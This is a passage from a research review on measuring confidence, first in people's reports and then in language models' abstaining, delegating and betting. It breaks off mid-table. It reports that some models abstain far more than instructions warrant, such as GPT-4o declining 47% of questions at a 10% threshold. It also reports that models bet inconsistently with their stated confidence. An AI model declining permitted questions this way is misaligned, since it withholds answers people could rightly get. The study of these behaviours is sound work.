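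The researchers then removed the question about belief and had 162 people choose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets. Each pair had one red and one blue ticket, with the same chances of winning as under the scoring rule. Only one ticket in the chosen pair would count, and people knew how likely it was to be the red one. When that likelihood was 20%, 50.6% of people chose a pair whose chances of winning were more equal than those of the best pair, and 19.8% chose a pair whose chances were less equal. When it was 30%, the figures were 38.3% and 18.5%. So at most 30% of people chose the pair most likely to win when the likelihood was 20%, and at most 43% did when it was 30%. Nobody had told them which pair was best, but the scoring rule works without such guidance only if people can see the best choice for themselves.

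### How a payment rule can change a study's conclusion

These errors matter if they lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. In 2007 Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund published a study of gender and competition in which people added numbers under a time limit. They could earn a fixed sum per correct answer or enter a four-person tournament that paid only the winner, at a higher rate. Men entered more often than women who performed equally well, partly because men were more confident of winning.

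Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with students in California, using the binarized rule to measure how likely the students thought they were to have come first. Among the 74 who didn't see the details of the payments, women put their chances 15 percentage points below those of men who had performed equally well. The gap was 4 points among the 68 who saw the details, and could easily have been due to chance. Men in the first group had reported more extreme beliefs than women, so a pull toward the centre would affect men more.

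The conclusion about competition changed too. In the group without the details, women were 26 percentage points less likely to enter the tournament, and adjusting for confidence reduced the gap to 15 points. In the group with the details, the gap was 36 points before the adjustment and 38 points after. A researcher who had only the second group's data would have concluded that confidence explains none of the difference between men and women.

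The samples are small, and the difference between a gap of 15 points and one of 4 could be due to chance. But the first result agrees with the original study, which paid participants $1 for correctly guessing their rank, and with a later study of 263 people by Recalde and Vesterlund that used the same simple question.

### Whether the result holds up

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the Pittsburgh data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull toward the centre. The reanalysis makes a mistake in the original analysis unlikely, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way.

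Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to ask 140 new participants at a conference for probabilities in the UK National Lottery, where the true odds are known, and to show half of them the details of the payments. Data collection ended in October 2025 with only eight participants, almost certainly too few to show whether seeing the details affected people's answers. The registry entry, last updated that November, gives no results.

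The best evidence on the other side comes from Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. Students in Ohio answered questions both alone and in pairs. Each pair had to agree on a number by chat, which let the researchers read what the students believed and whether they planned to report something else. One easy question asked for the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar in which 12 of 20 were red. Of those answering alone, 96.6% were right when they saw the details of the binarized payments and 92.1% when they didn't. But on a question about a coin flip, 84.8% were right with the details and 93.7% without. The chats contained very little sign of deliberate misreporting.

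Healy and Kagel also ran an online version of the Pittsburgh experiment and concluded that the results are sensitive to the interface. Their participants typed a number, for example, while the Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider. They ask readers not to call this a failed replication, because they had changed too much. Their two easiest probability questions had answers of 60% and 50%, which a pull toward the centre could shift only a little or not at all. The Pittsburgh students made most of their false reports at 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%. So the pull is real in the Pittsburgh data, but it is unclear how often it occurs with other interfaces and other people.

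Healy and Kagel also gave 60 students the bad formula described earlier, under which someone who reports a probability of q wins the prize with probability q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. On the jar question, reporting 100% would have won the prize 60% of the time, while honestly reporting 60% would have won it only 52% of the time. Yet 89.8% of the students answering alone gave the honest answer. People may dislike lying, or not bother to look for a better answer. Either way, accurate reports under a proper rule are weak evidence that the rule produced them.

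Healy and Kagel recommend replacing the scoring rule with a list of choices, as Holt does. Each row offers a choice between winning the prize if the event happens and winning it with a stated chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone with a credence of 80% should choose the event up to row 80 and the stated chance after it. The computer then picks one row at random and carries out the choice made there. Dienes and Seth's card test was in effect a single row, at 50%. A list is easier to understand because each row is an ordinary comparison, but it penalizes errors even less. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point, compared with one point under the scoring rule.

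Paying people for reporting their beliefs may not be worthwhile in every setting. Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared complex payment rules with simply asking people online. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their work, reports that the theoretical advantages of the rules did not always produce better data. Danz and colleagues, however, cite several earlier experiments in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. They object to rules whose details make people less truthful, and they conclude in their 2024 review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the most popular methods have this fault.

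### When the stake changes the confidence

Even a perfect payment rule could reveal only the credence a person has when she reports it, and the prospect of money may already have changed that credence. Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues (2018), in *Two sides of the same coin*, tested this by showing people two striped patches and asking which had the stronger contrast. The stake appeared only after they had answered. In the first experiment, 24 people learned on each trial that they could win €1, could lose €1, or had nothing at stake, and then rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

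The payment worked much like the list of choices. The computer drew a number between 50 and 100, and if it was higher than the person's confidence rating, she played a lottery with that percentage chance of success. Otherwise the result depended on whether her answer was right. An honest rating gave her the best chance of winning the euro, or of keeping it, so whether she stood to gain or lose it shouldn't have affected her rating.

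In an experiment by Lebreton and colleagues, each extra euro of possible gain raised confidence by about 2 percentage points, and each extra euro of possible loss lowered it by about as much. Ratings were therefore roughly 4 points higher when people could win €1 than when they could lose €1. Accuracy didn't change, as expected, because people answered before they saw the stake. Since people were overconfident on average, possible gains worsened their calibration and possible losses improved it. Lebreton and colleagues can't tell whether possible losses made people judge more carefully or just lowered their ratings, which would also have reduced their overconfidence.

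People may have misunderstood the payment rule and thought that a high rating would help them win. A second experiment, with 21 people, included a version in which payment depended only on whether the answer was right, and the confidence rating had no effect on it. Confidence still rose by 1.9 points per euro. In two further experiments, with 35 and 24 people, larger gains raised confidence more and larger losses lowered it more. Losses had about one and a half times the effect of gains. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* reports a similar difference in a learning task, where people were less confident when learning to avoid losses than to seek gains, though they performed equally well.

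In the first two experiments, stakes also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This improvement appeared when accurate ratings could win or save a euro, compared with when nothing was at stake. It didn't appear in the version where payment didn't depend on the ratings, so paying for accurate confidence seems to have made people use their evidence better. Larger stakes didn't improve the separation further, and Fleming and Dolan had found that they could make it worse.

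A bias of a few points costs people little. The researchers estimate that the bias caused by a €1 prospect would lower a calibrated person's chance of winning by about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who was already 11 points overconfident, as participants were when nothing was at stake, would lose another 0.75 points, because the penalty grows with the square of the total error. That is still less than a cent on a €1 stake, so people are unlikely to notice the loss and learn to correct the bias.

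### Which comparisons survive

More transparent stakes can therefore make reports less accurate, but inaccurate reports may still be useful for comparisons. Suppose everyone's report moves a quarter of the way from their credence toward 50%. Someone with a credence of 90% who is right 80% of the time would report 80% and look perfectly calibrated, which would hide her overconfidence. But her AUROC would stay the same, as Ruth's did when she lowered her ratings, and people with higher credences would still report higher numbers than people with lower ones.

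In real reports, the pull toward the centre is uneven. When Danz and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, the pull was 29% of the distance to the centre for chances of 20% and 80%, but only 15% for 30% and 70%. A stated chance of 80% would then produce an average report of about 71%, and a chance of 70% a report of about 67%. The order is preserved, but a 10-point difference shrinks to about 4, which a small study could easily miss. The gap in confidence between men and women may have disappeared in this way. Linda Babcock and colleagues (2017) also used the binarized rule, in a study of who agrees to do thankless tasks. The reported beliefs seemed too close to the centre, but they still differed between conditions in the same direction as people's behaviour.

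Comparisons of confidence are less safe when the stakes differ. Lebreton's results suggest that people who stand to gain money will report more confidence than people who stand to lose it, even if both have the same evidence. It is also less safe to compare confidence in answers people chose with confidence in answers they were given. Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton (2024), in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, found that money has a weaker effect on confidence when people haven't made the choice.

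Danz and colleagues suggest asking less precise questions. If a theory predicts that people will act differently once their credence passes 30%, a researcher can ask only whether it is above 30%, and can make a wrong answer cost more than a fraction of a cent. The answer doesn't give an exact number, but the Pittsburgh students often failed to report the exact number even when it was on the screen.

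## The case that language models act on graded confidence

Language models are easier to experiment on than people. A researcher can ask a model the same question in two separate conversations, once with a way to decline and once without, and the first answer won't affect the second. The researcher can also change the model's internal activity while it replies. Some of these experiments support the view that models have graded confidence and act on it, meaning that the more confident a model is that its answer is right, the more readily it answers or the more it stakes. The confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this to be true, just as Ruth, the invented forecaster, acted on graded confidence and still lost money.

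The fullest evidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team first measured several models' confidence, then let them abstain from answering. Next it raised or lowered a signal inside one model, and finally it told the models how confident they had to be to answer.

### Confidence first, then a way out

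The researchers wrote four possible answers for each of 1,000 hard factual questions. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The models first had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its choice.

These probabilities were much too high, so the researchers corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They chose the constant that best matched confidence to accuracy on another 1,000 questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4o it was 4.1, which would turn a probability of 98% into about 72% if there were only two options. After this correction, GPT-4o's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, with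 an AUROC of 0.75.

The models then received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. To encourage them to abstain, the prompt included the line "It's better to be safe than sorry" and a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Share of questions it declined | Accuracy on the rest | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
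| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |

(For Qwen and Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues give 73.1% and 60.5% as the accuracy on the rest, but the shares of right and wrong answers they report imply the figures in the table.)

All four models were slightly more accurate when they could abstain. GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.4 percentage points. If it had answered the same number of questions, choosing those with the highest measured confidence, it would have been right about 82% of the time, assuming that confidence follows normal curves. GPT-4o therefore used only part of the information in its confidence when it abstained.

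GPT-4o did about as well at this as people did in an earlier test. Assuming it kept its original answers, it answered 47% of the questions it had got right and 37% of those it had got wrong. That 10-point gap is close to the 13-point gap in high bets among the people who judged letter strings in 2007. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o sometimes changed its answer between the two versions and the people did a different task.

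The indifference point is the confidence at which a model declines to answer half the time. For GPT-4o it was 77%, and abstention changed gradually around it. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o declines about 27% of the time at 97% confidence and about 73% of the time at 57%. If it were maximising an exam score, an indifference point of 77% would mean it acted as if a wrong answer lost 3.3 times as many points as a right one gained. But the prompt stated no penalty for wrong answers, so there was no correct indifference point, and a less cautious prompt might well have produced a lower one.

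The 77% is also uncertain because it depends on which regression is used. It comes from one that includes other features of the questions, while the coefficients that Kumaran and colleagues list for confidence alone give 2.746/4.871, or about 56%. Both figures are on the corrected scale, where 77% corresponds to more than 99% before the correction. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that confidence affected whether GPT-4o abstained than of how much confidence it required to answer.

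Confidence was the best predictor of abstention that the researchers tested. Its effect was about ten times that of question difficulty, how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, or any feature of the question's wording. But a regression on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of only 0.106. Pseudo-R² measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much better a regression predicts individual decisions than the overall abstention rate does. It tends to be lower than the ordinary R² of a linear regression, but 0.106 still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

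Chance can't account for the rest, because the researchers ran GPT-4o with the usual randomness turned off. The measure may have missed part of the model's confidence. The confidence that models stated in words also helped predict when they would abstain, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, internal activity just before the answer predicted abstention well even after the researchers accounted for both measures. That activity could represent a richer form of confidence, or a tendency to decline certain questions that has little to do with confidence.

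The researchers also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. This was reasonable, since a model that almost never abstains gives little information about why it does. But it means the results describe only models that already use the option to abstain.

### Changing the signal inside the model

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it. For example, an obscure name might lower a model's confidence and separately trigger a learned habit of declining questions about obscure names. To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, which they could do because Google publishes the model's weights.

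As Gemma processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. It had strongly preferred answering to abstaining on 25 of them, and only slightly preferred answering on the other 25. The researchers averaged the numbers for each group and took the difference between the two averages. They then asked Gemma 500 other questions while adding a small multiple of that difference to its numbers to raise confidence, or subtracting it to lower confidence. This technique is called activation steering.

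Gemma declined about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% under the low-confidence push and 53.7% under the high-confidence push. It follows that the extra answers it gave under the high-confidence push were right about 51% of the time, only somewhat less often than those it gave under the low-confidence push.

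The researchers then estimated how much of the effect passed through confidence. They calculated how far steering moved probability from abstaining to the best answer, and how strongly that shift predicted the decision to answer. Multiplying the two gave 0.55, so by their calculation 67.1% of the total effect of 0.82 passed through confidence. Another 26.2% came from a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

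The 67.1% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Gemma gave whichever reply had the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The researchers measured confidence by the change in almost the same comparison. If steering had only made abstaining more attractive, without changing how likely Gemma thought its answer was to be right, this method would still have attributed much of the effect to confidence. The steering direction has the same problem, because the researchers chose it by comparing answering with abstaining. They could have avoided this problem by steering Gemma when it had no option to abstain and checking whether its confidence in its answers changed.

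*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes another steering experiment, which used a direction associated with questions that a given passage can't answer. Steering strongly along this direction raised abstention to 96.8% on unanswerable questions and to 95.2% on answerable ones. Steering can evidently make a model decline almost every question, whether or not the passage contains the answer.

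It is also unclear whether models normally use the signals that researchers steer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal features that indicate whether a model recognises a person, film or place. Steering these features could make the model refuse questions about those it recognised or invent facts about those it didn't. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) retested two of the features in a small Gemma model. Strongly steering the "unknown" feature still made the model abstain. But setting either feature to its value on a matched prompt, a change of the size that occurs naturally, reproduced only a small part of the usual difference in abstention between known and unknown names.

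Che and Li didn't test the direction that Kumaran's team used. That team's push was also much gentler, at most 6% of the overall size of the model's activity, whereas Ferrando and colleagues used a push about twice the size of the activity itself. But a push that is small compared with the model's overall activity can still be large along a particular direction. The steering results show that Gemma contains a signal that can control abstention, and the signal probably includes some confidence, but it's unclear from these results how much of Gemma's ordinary abstention depends on it.

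### Telling a model how sure to be

In the last phase, the researchers told each model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, answer if that probability was above a threshold, and otherwise ask for outside advice. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and each model saw every question at every threshold.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and at any threshold it abstained more on questions where its original confidence had been low. The threshold and confidence had about equally strong effects. Adding confidence to a regression that already included the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241. We would expect this pattern if the model were comparing its confidence with the threshold, at least roughly.

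It was important to measure GPT-4o's confidence before it read the threshold. When the researchers instead used the probabilities it gave its answers afterward, these predicted abstention almost perfectly, and the threshold seemed hardly to matter. A model that is about to abstain has already moved probability away from its answers, so measuring confidence at that point partly records the decision.

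The models didn't follow the rule exactly. The table shows the threshold at which each model would abstain half the time when it is 80% confident, and how far that threshold moves when confidence rises by one point.

| Model | Threshold for abstaining half the time at 80% confidence | Change per point of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Following the rule | 80% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 1.05 |
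| Qwen 80B | 67% | 1.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 1.80 |

GPT-4o was far too cautious. Moon points out that it declined 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed the rule would have answered all of them. DeepSeek came closest to the rule on average, but its abstention rate changed least sharply with the threshold. If the threshold were 20 points below the figure in the table, DeepSeek would still abstain about 38% of the time.

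Higher thresholds should also produce more accurate answers. Each 10-point increase raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1.1 points. If its confidence were accurate and it followed the rule, it would be right more than 90% of the time at a 90% threshold. It almost certainly fell short of that, since it was right 64% of the time when it had to answer every question and gained only about 10 points in total.

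The result for Gemma also depended on the prompt. With the wording used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%, and the threshold had no reliable effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instructions. With 13 of these, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. The researchers used the paraphrase that made it abstain on every question at that threshold.

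Choosing the prompt this way makes Gemma look more responsive to thresholds than it usually is. This weakens the claim about confidence less, because the researchers didn't select the prompt for how well confidence predicted abstention. But even with the chosen prompt, adding confidence raised the pseudo-R² only from 0.342 to 0.368. Gemma could act on an instructed threshold, but whether it did depended on a change of wording that would hardly matter to a person. In other experiments, models have ignored stated penalties altogether.

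### Answering or handing over

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, found independent support in a game that sets no thresholds and doesn't ask the model how confident it is. The model sees how a teammate did on earlier questions, then either answers each new question or lets the teammate answer, aiming to maximise the team's score. If the teammate is right with frequency q, the model should answer whenever its credence in its own answer is above q. This resembles the choice between a judgement and a shuffled card in Dienes and Seth's experiment, with the teammate in place of the card.

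Many of the models delegated more often on questions they had got wrong in an earlier test, even after Ackerman accounted for features such as topic and length. The link was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3 between being right earlier and choosing to answer, across 17 models and four sets of questions. But whether a model had been right is a crude measure of its confidence. When Ackerman instead measured confidence by how evenly a model had spread its probability over the possible answers, the best model's correlation was nearly 0.5.

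Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more on questions with numerical answers, though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose when to delegate well enough for the team to outscore both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Newer models generally did better, and the newest in the study date from August 2025, so current models may have improved further.

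### Play money on other models' answers

Abstaining and delegating are yes-or-no choices. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether models can also vary the size of a bet. Six models first answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, such as whether 9,835,109 is prime. Three other models then saw each question and a short description of each answering model, predicted whether that model's answer was right, and staked between 1 and 100,000 coins of an invented currency, LLMCoin, at even odds.

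A model began each run with 1 million coins and bet in four rounds of 150 bets. Its total stakes in a round could not exceed the coins it had, and it learned the results after each round. Each betting model completed three runs, and together the models placed 5,400 bets.

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Predictions that were right | Expected gain per coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% | 0.48 |
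| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% | 0.52 |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% | 0.78 |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% | 0.98 |

Predictions were more accurate at each higher stake level. With only these four levels, the AUROC is about 0.62. At the largest stakes, only 2 of 170 predictions were wrong. Plain predictions of "right" or "wrong" would not have shown which ones were that reliable.

The sizes of the stakes were much less sensible. The last column shows the average profit per coin staked at even money, 2c − 1, where c is the share of predictions that were right. A coin staked on predictions that were right 73.9% of the time earns about half as much as one staked on predictions that were right 98.8% of the time, but the models staked at least 40 times as much on their surest predictions as on their least sure. Taken alone, a bet with a 74% chance of winning at even odds deserves far more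 than a token stake. A bettor following the Kelly criterion, a rule for making a bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run, would stake 48% of the bankroll on a single such bet.

The models couldn't do that on 150 bets at once, and a small stake may make sense when there are better uses for the money. A bettor who cared only about expected coins would put the maximum of 100,000 on the surest predictions until the money ran out, and 1 coin on everything else. The models didn't follow this strategy either. Given how their bankrolls grew, it would have produced roughly 850 bets of 100,000 coins, but they made only 170 bets of 40,000 or more.

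If each model in Todasco's study had made the same predictions but ignored confidence, dividing all its coins equally among the 150 bets in every round, its coins would have multiplied by twice its accuracy each round. The nine runs would then have ended with an average of 7.0 million coins, compared with the actual average of 6.7 million. Qwen 3 Max did better than it would have with equal stakes, while Grok 4 and Mistral Large 2 did worse on average.

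Some of the apparent link between stakes and confidence also comes from changes between rounds. The models had more to bet as the game went on, and their accuracy rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last as they learned from the results. If every bet within a round had been the same size, that size would have grown from about 6,700 coins to about 29,000. Bets of up to 10,000 coins would then have been right about 77% of the time on average and larger ones about 86%, which is close to the two middle rows of the table. Equal betting can't explain the 98.8% accuracy, though, because accuracy was below 90% in every round of every run.

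Todasco carried out only nine betting runs, by hand, and the questions were easy for most of the answering models. Four of the six got at least 90% right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Always predicting that the four strong models were right and the two weak ones wrong would have succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the betting models. Even the largest bets needn't reflect fine judgement, since three of the strong models got 99% of the questions with numerical answers right.

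All these bets were on other models' answers. A betting model could learn which models were strong from the descriptions and the first results, and then bet more on them, without any sense of how likely its own answers were to be right.

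## The case that models' words and actions come apart

A model's stakes can rise with its confidence on average while some of its bets still contradict that confidence, as when it gives an event a 70% chance and then bets against it at even money. Several teams have compared the confidence that models report with what they do when they face a price or a penalty, and the two often don't match. These results are the main reason to doubt that a model's stated confidence predicts how it will act.

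### Forecasting one way and betting the other

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. It is the first version of a study later retitled *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models on 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions had opened after the models' training data ended and had attracted at least 100 forecasters.

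They measured each model's confidence by asking for a probability and, separately, by reading its token probabilities. In another prompt they gave the model $100 and a market price taken from Metaculus, and required it to bet. One version told it to maximise its expected money. Another told it to maximise the logarithm of its money, which leads to the Kelly criterion. Under that rule, someone with a credence of c who can buy a $1 contract at a lower price p should stake the fraction

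(c − p)/(1 − p)

of her capital. With a credence of 70% and a price of 50 cents, that is $40 out of $100. If she cares only about expected money, she should stake the whole $100.

Bad bets might only show that a model can't do this arithmetic, so the researchers first tried a fair coin. With heads priced at 25 cents, the Kelly bet is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75 of the capital, or $33.33 on heads. Most of the models could bet correctly in artificial cases like this one. (One of the two worked examples in the coin prompt is wrong. It recommends betting $13.30 on "No" with a credence of 15% in "Yes" and a price of 25 cents, when the Kelly bet is $40. The slip shouldn't matter for the coin, because the cheap side there is "Yes".)

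On the Metaculus questions, Pal and colleagues checked whether each model bet on the side that was underpriced according to its own confidence. A model that is 70% sure of an event should buy "Yes" at 50 cents, but should buy "No" if "Yes" costs 90 cents. No model chose the right side more than 79% of the time under any measure of confidence or goal the researchers used, and the GPT models often did worse than a coin toss. When told to maximise the logarithm of their money, most models bet amounts that were further from the best amount, on average, than betting nothing would have been.

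However, the bets weren't random. Each model's choices of side under the two goals had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90, so something fairly stable other than its measured confidence was making it prefer one side.

### What the market price can and can't explain

One objection is that a sensible bettor learns from the price. If more than a hundred forecasters together put an event at 50%, someone who puts it at 70% should wonder what the others know. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) supports this objection in a different kind of market, where people bet on which words will come up in companies' earnings calls. Models made better-calibrated forecasts there when they treated the market's probability as a baseline to evaluate.

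But learning from a price should normally shrink a bet without reversing it. Suppose a bettor moves a fraction w of the way from her credence c to the price p. The gap between her new credence and the price is

(1 − w)(c − p),

which has the same sign as before unless w is 1. If she moves from 70% to 60% and the price is 50 cents, her Kelly bet falls from $40 to $20, but she still bets on "Yes". If she cares only about expected money, she doesn't even reduce the stake.

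One exception is a bettor who adopts the market price completely. She has no reason to bet, but the prompt required a bet, so she might pick a side arbitrarily. That would move the rate of agreement towards 50%, but not below it.

The other exception is a bettor who has evidence that the market price doesn't reflect. Suppose her evidence moves her from even odds to 70%, or 7 to 3. The price is 90 cents, or 9 to 1, and reflects entirely separate evidence. Multiplying the odds gives 21 to 1, or about 95%. She should buy "Yes" at 90 cents, although she would have bought "No" based on her original credence of 70%. This probably didn't happen often on Metaculus, because the forecasters could follow the news after the models' training data ended, and they probably had most of the information a model had about a question.

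The reversals therefore need another explanation, and one possibility is how the researchers measured confidence. To get token probabilities, they asked a model to reply "T" if it thought the event would happen and "F" if it didn't, without reasoning first. A model that gives an event a 20% chance should reply "F". If it is certain that 20% is less than half, it may put 99% of its probability on "F", and the researchers would record its confidence in the event as 1%. At a price of 10 cents, the model would be right to buy "Yes", but they would count that as a bet against its belief. But this can't explain the mismatch with stated probabilities.

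A model's credence may also change between the two prompts if it reasons again before betting. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. But random changes of this kind should also have made bets under the two goals disagree with each other, and those bets mostly agreed.

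A stable bias towards one side fits better, and the betting prompt may have encouraged one. The version Pal and colleagues print has one worked example, in which the estimate is 10 points above the market price and the right bet is on "Yes". Models that relied on this example would bet on "Yes" too often. Others may have bet on the outcome they thought more likely instead of the one that was underpriced. The coin check couldn't reveal that mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

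Without the individual bets, we can't tell how much each of these contributed. The experiment is good evidence that a probability taken from one prompt poorly predicted how these models bet in another, but weaker evidence that they bet against what they believed at the time.

Pal and colleagues also asked whether well-calibrated models act more consistently. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17 across their tests, and for betting alone it ranged from −0.46 to 0.25. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so these figures don't rule out a substantial link. But they give no reason to rely on a good calibration score instead of observing what a model does.

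### Search tools and sceptical users

Betting on Metaculus is an unusual task for a chatbot, so Pal and colleagues also tested models on two tasks that are more ordinary. In one, they gave models 400 trivia questions and a search tool that would return reliable answers, and told them to use the tool only if they were unsure. A model that acts on its confidence should search more often when its confidence is low, but the models didn't do this reliably.

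In the other test, a simulated user told the model that its answer was wrong. The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and checked whether the model kept more of its answers in the more confident groups. A score of 1 means the share of answers it kept always rose with confidence, and −1 means it always fell. GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, averaged over four sets of questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. So the GPT models, which had often bet on the wrong side, were the most consistent when a user challenged them.

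The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence, so the choice of measure accounts for much of the apparent gap between words and actions, at least in this case. The small Llama model scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions when confidence was measured by token probabilities, which suggests that it gave up its surest answers first. It scored 0.64 on the same questions when confidence was measured by agreement among repeated samples, which suggests that it tended to defend them. Across all four sets, Llama kept 43% of its right answers and only 20% of its wrong ones, so some signal of correctness was affecting its behaviour.

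Another weakness of the score is that it uses only the order of the groups. A model that kept 50% of its least confident answers and 51% of its most confident ones, with the share rising steadily in between, would score a perfect 1. So even the GPT models' good results don't show how strongly their confidence affected what they did.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

A penalty for wrong answers is a cleaner test than a market price, because a price gives the bettor information and a penalty doesn't. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test with such a penalty, RiskEval, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told ten models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose a stated number of points and "ABSTAIN" would earn nothing. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, so the confidence needed to justify answering ranged from about 9% to about 99%.

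On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the models abstained about as often at high penalties as at low ones and kept answering most questions. Their stated confidence hardly changed either. That stability is a strength, since a penalty has no bearing on whether an answer is right, and people's confidence does shift with the stakes. It also means the models could have used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain, but they did not.

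Wang and colleagues calculated how the models would have scored under an outside rule that accepted an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the right threshold for the penalty. To compare results across penalties, they divided the points by 1 plus the penalty. At a penalty of 100, a right answer then earns about 0.01 and a wrong one loses about 0.99. The table shows average scores at penalties of 10 or more, including results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

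| Model | Last Exam, model decides | Last Exam, outside rule | GPQA, model decides | GPQA, outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | +0.007 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | +0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | +0.002 |

The outside rule saved these models a lot of points, but abstaining on every question would score zero, which is higher than every score in the first two columns, even with the rule. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rule helped mainly by making the models abstain often, which it could have done even if their confidence had been unrelated to which answers were wrong. GPT-5 nano did best there because its stated confidence averaged only 51% and so rarely reached the 91% needed at a penalty of 10. On GPQA, the rule produced a few scores just above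 zero, which is better evidence that the confidence was useful. Scores far above zero weren't possible, because a right answer earns at most 0.09 at these penalties.

The rule can also lower a model's score. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-5 nano was right about 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of 81%. Applying the rule across all penalties reduced its score slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425, because the rule discarded too many right answers.

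So the experiment is strong evidence that the models ignored the penalty, but less clear evidence that they failed to use good information. The prompt may have contributed. After the scoring was explained, the instructions were to provide a best answer and state a confidence, which reads like a request to answer. Wang and colleagues tried adding an instruction to use this confidence and reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't high enough, but that made almost no difference. However, the prompt still included the request for a best answer, and it didn't give the confidence threshold that the penalty implied.

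### Rewarding "I don't know"

A few months later, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got models to guess less by changing only the prompt. In *I-CALM*, they told the model it would score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked for its confidence and gave it five norms, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." A model with credence c has an expected score of 2c − 1 if it answers, which is higher than 0.4 only when c is above 70%, so it should answer only then.

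After each "I don't know", the researchers made the model guess anyway, to check whether it had declined the questions it would have got wrong or had simply declined more questions. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini. With no special instructions, it answered 97% of a set of factual questions, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Out of every 100 questions, its wrong answers fell from about 52 to 20, while its right answers fell only from about 45 to 36.

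Zong and colleagues then removed one part of the prompt at a time:

| Prompt given to GPT-5 mini | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
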